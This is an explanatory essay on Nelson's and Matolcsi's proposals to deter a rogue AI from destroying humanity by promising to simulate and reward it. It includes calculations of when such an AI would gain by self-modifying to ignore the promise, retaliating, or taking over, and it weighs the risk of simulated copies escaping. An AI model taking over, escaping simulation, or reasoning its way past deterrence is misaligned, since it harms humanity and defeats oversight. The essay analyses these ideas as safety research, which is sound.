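In one reply, Nelson agreed that deterrence would necessarily fail if all AIs modified themselves to ignore threats from every agent, including agents they consider irrational, and if every deterrence simulation counted as a threat. He asked why anyone should believe either premise, and whether the commenter had a concrete definition of "threat" in mind.

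Irrational agents expose a weakness in the AI's plan to ignore threats. The plan protects the AI only from people who give up once they see that it will ignore their threats. If someone carries out threats regardless, the AI suffers the punishment and gains nothing. Before it has looked at the world, the AI does not know which kind of people it will face.

Whether Nelson's proposal counts as blackmail depends on the definition. Participants in a LessWrong discussion considered defining blackmail as a threat that leaves the victim with less than in the status quo, although one of them saw no reason in game theory to treat such threats differently from others. By that definition, Nelson's promise to the AI that wants C might not be blackmail. Without the promise, nobody in the good future would create the copy or calculate C for it. If the copy misbehaves and people shut it off, C remains uncalculated,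 as it would have been anyway. If the copy behaves well, the AI gets something it would not otherwise have had. An AI that ignored threats but accepted offers could therefore still accept this one. The torture in Elga's story of Dr. Evil is more clearly a threat, since the duplicate would be better off if nobody had created him.

When the argument came up again later in 2010, another reply was that people might intend to punish the copy whether or not they expected it to make itself unable to understand. The AI might foresee this and decide not to modify itself. A commenter then worked out when modification would be worthwhile, using three probabilities as the AI estimates them:

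- Pb is the probability that it completes its calculation if it turns the Earth into computronium.
- Pg is the probability that it completes its calculation if it leaves the Earth alone.
- Pn is the probability that it is not in a simulation.

If the AI modifies itself, it ignores the promise and converts the Earth. It succeeds with probability Pb if its world is real and never succeeds if it is in a simulation, so its chance of success is Pb × Pn, where Pn is the probability that its world is real. If it does not modify itself, it leaves the Earth alone and succeeds with probability Pg. Modifying itself is therefore rational only if Pb × Pn > Pg.

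If Pb is 0.99 and Pg is 0.90, Pn must exceed 0.90 / 0.99, or about 0.91, for the AI to do better by modifying itself. An AI that is 95% sure its world is real has a 94% chance of success if it modifies itself, which is better than 90%. An AI that thinks the odds are even would have just under a 50% chance, so it should leave itself as it is. With the coin model's values, 1 for Pb and 0.999 for Pg, Pn must exceed 0.999, which is the break-even probability. The commenter added that Pn depends on the AI's prior beliefs, because nothing it observes in a perfect simulation could change them. He or she concluded that people should not build an AI that rejects the simulation argument.

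The two conditions agree because the calculation treats self-modification as a takeover that the AI has decided on in advance. An unmodified AI that took over would have the same chance of success, Pb × Pn. Making itself unable to understand the promise helps the AI further only if the modification changes what the simulators do. The calculation assumes that it does not, since every copy that takes over fails, including those that could no longer respond to the promise. The objection from May assumes instead that people will see the modification and give up, so the inequality cannot settle the disagreement.

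The result changes if the simulators let every modified copy take over and finish its calculation. A modified AI's chance of success is then Pb in both worlds, and Pb is larger than Pg, so modification is always the better choice. If the simulators shut down only a fraction f of the modified copies, the AI's chance is Pb × (1 − f × (1 − Pn)). With the same values for Pb and Pg, and even odds of being in a simulation, modification is better unless the simulators shut down at least 18% of these copies. As worded, Nelson's first promise makes no exception for modified copies, because it depends on what a copy does and not on what it understands.

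People might also inspect the AI's program, see that it would ignore the promise, and never run the copy. This would help an AI like AIXI, which could then be sure that it was the original and had nothing to lose. But an AI that wants C calculated in every possible future would be no better off than if its copy were shut down, because in the good future no copy would earn the reward and nobody would calculate C.

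The AI may also have no chance to act before it learns of the promise. In Nelson's AIXI post, the inhabitants can ignore everything their AI outputs for a long initial period while it reads their stored knowledge. The AI would then read the promise before it could alter itself, unless it could do so internally rather than through its outputs.

### Policies of ignoring coercion

Some AIs might refuse to respond from the start, without any modification. Nelson's 2007 list includes an AI with an "anti-social" goal of never letting anyone manipulate it through rewards or punishments, even when giving in would serve its other goals. Presenting the promise as an offer instead of a threat would therefore not influence it. Refusing satisfies this goal, though it may damage the others, and Nelson did not include this AI among those he called irrational.

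His 2012 list describes an AI whose decision theory, the rule by which it chooses actions, treats this type of deterrence as coercion and either ignores it or retaliates. Such a policy can be useful because an agent that gives in to simulated threats invites more of them from anyone with enough computing power. The rogue AI could also use the same method against people. In the 2010 thread, one commenter asked why people should not help an Unfriendly AI if it was much more likely to arise than a Friendly one and could outweigh the Friendly AI's threats or offers.

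An AI that ignores only coercion might still accept a trade, if it defines coercion by whether the promise leaves it worse off. But people writing the promise decades earlier could not know how the AI would define coercion. If the AI ignored them, they would be no worse off than if they had promised nothing. Retaliation is more dangerous, because an AI that would otherwise have left humanity alone might attack people for trying to coerce it.

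## Would anyone keep the promise, and what would it cost?

Once a Friendly AI exists, the danger that led people to make the promise has passed. Running a deterrence simulation in 2050 would use resources and bring them no benefit, and the AI of 2040 can work this out too.

### Keeping a promise after the danger has passed

In one line of his comment on *Things that could go wrong*, Michael Vassar suggested that people might be incapable of the necessary precommitment. Nelson did not address this in his reply. Five years later, in *Things that could go wrong (version 2)*, he called the problem a "credibility gap" and described two forms of it. People might no longer want to honour obligations they had taken on before the Friendly AI existed. Or, if the policy they had endorsed was vague, they might fulfil it in whatever way was most convenient, with no real effect, such as by running one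 crude simulation that no AI would mistake for reality. He also listed the possibility that nobody would bother to run a proper simulation, even if it took few resources.

The same list includes the opposite case, in which the promise is unnecessary because the Friendly AI might follow a decision theory that leads it to spend limited resources on deterrence anyway, even against people's wishes at the time. Nate Soares defended this kind of reasoning in a comment on Matolcsi's 2024 post, using a standard puzzle called Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver who is good at predicting people finds a traveller stranded in the desert, and will give him a lift only if he predicts that the traveller will pay on reaching town. Once in town, the traveller seems to gain nothing by paying. Soares would pay even without an earlier commitment, because when he imagines refusing, he imagines having died in the desert.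 He thought some successful civilisations would look for the points where their own history could have gone wrong, and reward whoever could save the branches where it did.

A Friendly AI that reasoned like this would make the promise credible, but nobody in 2007 could know that it would reason this way. The rogue AI does not need to be sure that people will keep the promise, though. Another commenter on Matolcsi's post thought that an AI with no idea whether people would keep their word would put the chance at 50% and still accept the deal. In the coin model, with even odds of a Friendly AI and one simulation, the AI accepts if it sees a chance of just over one in a thousand that people will keep the promise.

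### The Open Promise

Nelson tried to make the promise cheap to keep in *The Open Promise*, a blog post of 7 November 2007. The pledge keeps the idea of his second SL4 proposal, in which an AI chooses the promise afterwards. The AI may choose a promise only if it meets these conditions:

- Fulfilling it requires no action before the singularity (the arrival of superhuman AI).
- It takes about 0.00001 of people's later resources, or less. It requires nothing that society then considers blatantly unethical, and each individual may refuse any act that he considers blatantly unethical himself.
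- Committing to it publicly in advance, without knowing its text, raises expected utility by a factor of at least 0.00001, both for humanity and for those who make the pledge. The measure of utility is mankind's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought more carefully.

If no promise meets the conditions, nobody owes anything. If several do, the AI generally gives more weight to a larger benefit than to a smaller loss.

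Nelson's example is a promise that lowers the chance of humanity's destruction from 50% to less than 49.9995%. This raises the chance of survival from 50% to just over 50.0005%, a relative increase of one part in 100,000. The promise would need to deter only one in 100,000 of the AIs that would otherwise destroy humanity. The benefit at this threshold equals the maximum cost, so a promise with the smallest benefit and the largest cost would barely be worth making, unless Nelson meant the benefit after subtracting the cost.

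The low cost gives people less reason to break the promise. For someone with $50,000, a hundred-thousandth is 50 cents. But people would still need a motive to keep the promise, such as honesty or loyalty to their former selves.

Matolcsi wanted to commit himself to his own version of the scheme because he expected his motives to change. In 2024 he was afraid that AI would kill everyone he loved, and giving up a small fraction of the universe to prevent that seemed obviously worthwhile. A million years after a happy outcome, he might see only a strange trade that had left him with ten fewer planets. He described the commitment as his present self yelling at his future self to hand them over anyway.

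Wei Dai, who has written extensively on decision theory, asked why the future self should listen. A child might tell its future self to spend all its money on comic books and action figures, but the adult would ignore it. Matolcsi answered that the adult would usually comply if the child had asked for only a hundred-millionth of the money. Wei Dai replied that an adult might comply out of moral uncertainty about what people owe their former selves, but future people may have no such uncertainty. Extra money also matters less to people who already have a lot of it, whereas future utilitarians may value each additional galaxy as much as the last. To them, losing a hundred-millionth of everything would be a real loss, and Nelson's limit is a thousand times larger.

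But only a few people have to keep the promise, because it takes a small share of resources. Matolcsi calculated that if everyone now alive received an equal share of the universe, 80 people would own about a hundred-millionth of it. In that case, 8,000 people could provide the same amount by each giving up 1% of their share. This works only in a future where individuals own resources and are allowed to use them for schemes that most people consider pointless.

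Another commenter, Buck, advised Matolcsi to promise only to think carefully about the argument after the singularity, because such deals might expose people to blackmail. Matolcsi worried that a future self with nothing at stake would think carefully and decide not to honor the deal. He finally made a weaker promise. If humanity wins, he will remember how frightening the earlier period was and advocate the scheme, spending a significant fraction of his resources on it if necessary, provided that no new objection has emerged and the scheme requires giving up only a small fraction of the universe.

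That proviso leaves room for the convenient excuses Nelson worried about. The Open Promise is stricter in one respect, because an AI chooses the terms and ranks them by how much good they do. But it also allows excuses, since people who did not want to keep it could decide that the simulations were blatantly unethical. The rogue AI would have to estimate how likely they were to do so.

### How many AIs would people have to simulate?

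One objection, raised on LessWrong in 2010, was that even people who meant to keep the promise would not have the resources to simulate every rogue AI that might have existed. A commenter raised it again in 2024, supposing that it takes 100 bits to describe one of the possible AIs. There would then be 2^100 of them, or about 10^30, and people could not reward each one with planets. Matolcsi replied that people could spin a "big quantum wheel" and deal with whichever AI came up, which is much the same answer as that of the 2010 commenter who had proposed a random sample.

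None of these commenters wrote out the general calculation, but it is short. Let q be the probability that humanity builds a Friendly AI, and let k be the number of rogue AIs that people then simulate, each drawn at random from those that might have arisen. If a fraction s of the possible rogue AIs share a goal, the odds that an AI with that goal is simulated rather than real are qks to (1 − q)s. The s cancels, as in the earlier example of an AI that wants the digits of pi, so the odds are qk to 1 − q however rare the goal is.

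Suppose humanity had only a 1% chance of building a Friendly AI and would run a single simulation. Every rogue AI should then assign a 1% probability to being in a simulation, ten times the break-even probability in the coin model.

| Chance of a Friendly AI | Simulation probability with one simulation | Simulations needed to exceed 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 11 |
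| One in a million | 0.000001 | About 1,000 |

The calculation assumes that people keep the promise. If they keep it with probability f, the odds become fqk to 1 − q. With a 1% chance of a Friendly AI (q = 0.01) and one simulation (k = 1), f must be at least about one in ten. Planning more simulations can make up for a lower f, so with 100 simulations f need only be about one in a thousand.

It also assumes that the AI gives every copy the same weight as an original, which AIXI, for one, does not do, and that the sample matches the true distribution of rogue AIs. Soares at first thought that people could not match it. He compared the civilisations that really exist across the quantum branches to thin, wiggly lines etched on a disk. Simulators could easily pick a random point on the disk, but picking only points on the lines would be much harder. Most of the AIs they simulated would never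 have arisen anywhere, and the real ones would hardly ever be simulated.

Matolcsi offered Soares a bet, and Soares gave up the objection while they were discussing its terms in private. He accepted that a rogue AI should take the deal even if the simulators' guesses are spread very widely, as long as the simulations are convincing and the AI cannot predict any difference between the goals of simulated and real AIs. Random errors do no harm, because they are as likely to favour a given goal as to neglect it. But if the simulators' methods consistently missed one type of AI, an AI of that type could be confident that it was real.

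### What could make a simulation too expensive?

The calculation counts simulations but leaves out the resources each one takes. The 2010 commenter who objected that nobody could simulate every rogue AI also objected that the proposal assumes accurate simulations take few resources. If the AI worked out that its universe does not allow detailed simulations with any plausible amount of resources, it should think it is probably not in one. Nelson's 2012 list also includes the possibility that a useful simulation would take a prohibitive amount of resources. People would then have no obligation under the Open Promise, because a promise that required such a simulation would not meet the limit of a hundred-thousandth.

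gwern0's suggestion that the AI might deliberately use up computing power makes the problem worse, since the simulators must pay for whatever the copy decides to compute. Matolcsi thought that running the simulations would probably cost little compared with the planets he wanted to give away. He also suggested simulating a similar Earth in a much smaller universe, so that an AI in a small universe would suspect that a larger one lay outside. None of them estimated how much computing a convincing simulation would take.

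A simulation could also endanger the people who run it. *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* lists a non-negligible risk that the copy escapes and causes a civilisation-wide catastrophe. The people of 2050 would be risking a world that is already safe. If an escape would destroy everything, a one in 100,000 chance of escape carries an expected loss equal to the most the Open Promise allows people to spend. A thousand simulations would stay within that limit only if each had a chance of escape below one in 100 million. The Friendly AI would have to prevent an escape, and Nelson's scheme relies on it being much more capable than the copy.

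Matolcsi's reward also requires people to let the copy out on purpose, because a copy that behaves well receives real planets. He would forbid it to torture sentient beings there. Some AIs might want things so terrible that giving them any planets would be an atrocity. He would try to negotiate a substitute with such an AI. His example is an AI that loves hunting foxes and accepts 30 planets of robot foxes instead of ten of real ones. If no acceptable substitute exists, the AI has no reason to cooperate.

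It may also be wrong to run the simulations at all. To test whether an AI will kill everyone, the simulators need a world with people in it, and some of the AIs they test will kill those people. Nelson recognised in 2012 that the simulations might violate a future society's rules about creating intelligence. In his original proposal, people also shut down any copy that misbehaves.

Matolcsi proposed that every being the simulators create should end up happy to have been created. He would prefer simulated humans with no inner experience, or characters played by consenting actors from outside the simulation. If the AI would notice the difference, he would give the simulated humans an afterlife good enough to make even those who had suffered grateful. Most misbehaving copies of the AI could live on a server. That would not deter an AI that cared only about its own survival, so he would switch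 off at least three-quarters of the uncooperative copies of such AIs.

The AI itself is harder to protect. If people refused to simulate sentient AIs, a sentient AI could conclude that its world was real. Matolcsi accepted this problem for an AI that was always miserable. It would know that nobody following his rule would have created it in a simulation, and it could then kill everyone without fear of losing a reward. He thought that such an AI was unlikely and that the rule mattered more. Because the Open Promise has an ethical exemption, it also cannot deter anything that people would refuse to simulate on moral grounds.

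### Who would pay?

Matolcsi considers bargaining with a different type of AI from Nelson's. His main example is an AI that tries to make as many paperclips as possible, so people would have to offer it more than it would lose by sparing them.

Matolcsi thought the loss might be larger than one planet, because the AI might have to delay its expansion into space to keep the Earth habitable. He cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that one part in five billion of the reachable universe passes out of reach each year. Allowing for competition from aliens, Matolcsi put the loss from a year's delay at no more than one part in 100 million. He believed that enough people now alive care about their friends and families that together they would give up one part in ten million in return.

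Whether this is enough depends on q, humanity's chance of building a Friendly AI. Suppose that the AI values resources equally wherever they are, and that both futures contain the same amount. If people in the good future give out a total share R in rewards, and the AI in the bad future gives up a share c, the AI gains from the deal when q × R > (1 − q) × c. With Matolcsi's figures, q must be above about 9%. If people gave Nelson's maximum of a hundred-thousandth, q would only have to be above 0.1%. The number of simulations doesn't affect this condition, because the AI values a thousand small rewards as much as one large reward with the same total. This is why Soares thought the number irrelevant. It still matters for an AI like the one in the coin model, which can get almost everything it wants from a single reward.

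Soares doubted that the survivors would have enough to trade. If humanity's chance of survival were 2^−75, they could give away their whole universe and still struggle to secure a single star for the people in the doomed branches. He argued that people whose history split from ours only at the last moment would care about us, but almost all of them would be dead too. More people would survive in branches that split off generations ago, but they would have a vast number of other doomed populations to save.

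He also suspected that survivors with enough resources to keep the promise would prefer to use them for themselves, since one big universe might be more than twice as good as two small ones. Matolcsi replied that many people would obviously give up a few planets to save an Earth, and that they could do so without the agreement of those who would not. He added that people who warn others that AI will kill their children should admit it if they would not give up a billionth of the future's resources to prevent those deaths.

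On the odds, he argued that many chance events over several years could change the result, such as a war over Taiwan that halted chip production. He thought that if these events together could alter humanity's chances by no more than 2^−75, Soares would do more good buying malaria bed nets than working on AI safety. Soares answered that the work still matters in the worlds where it can make a difference. He agreed that 75 chance events, placed 50 years ago, could very likely have saved a doomed world. His best guess was that it would now take more than 75, but he had not thought about it in detail and expected that arguments could change his mind.

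Another commenter proposed a kind of insurance, in which civilisations that do not yet know whether they will succeed agree that the winners will rescue the losers. If evolved life controlled 1% of all resources and used a millionth of that for rescues, one part in 100 million of all resources would go to them, which the commenter thought was enough. Soares accepted the 1% figure for life in general, though not for humanity, but doubted that aliens would use a millionth of their resources to help strangers. He compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a large tumour who asks to join an insurance pool against cancer. The commenter replied that the smoker should have joined at the age of ten, before he started smoking. The pool therefore depends on civilisations honouring an agreement they would have made before they knew their chances, and the winners would be tempted to break it, as Nelson's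 promise-keepers would be in 2050.

Even after conceding the point about sampling, Soares thought the scheme amounted to the AI selling humanity to aliens. The aliens would not need to use a simulation, since they could offer to buy the people or records of their minds. Some might buy out of a sense of obligation, but he expected many to act on whims, so the result might be strange rather than pleasant.

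If aliens pay, a human promise may contribute very little. Matolcsi argued that if humans decide to pay, that is evidence that other civilisations will too, so humans would be partly responsible for their own rescue. Soares compared this to a child who watches a firefighter carry a woman out of a burning building and says he would do the same if he were big and strong. Matolcsi accepted the comparison for rescuers only distantly related to us, but rejected it for survivors who are genetic copies of people now alive, because their decisions would be closely correlated with ours.
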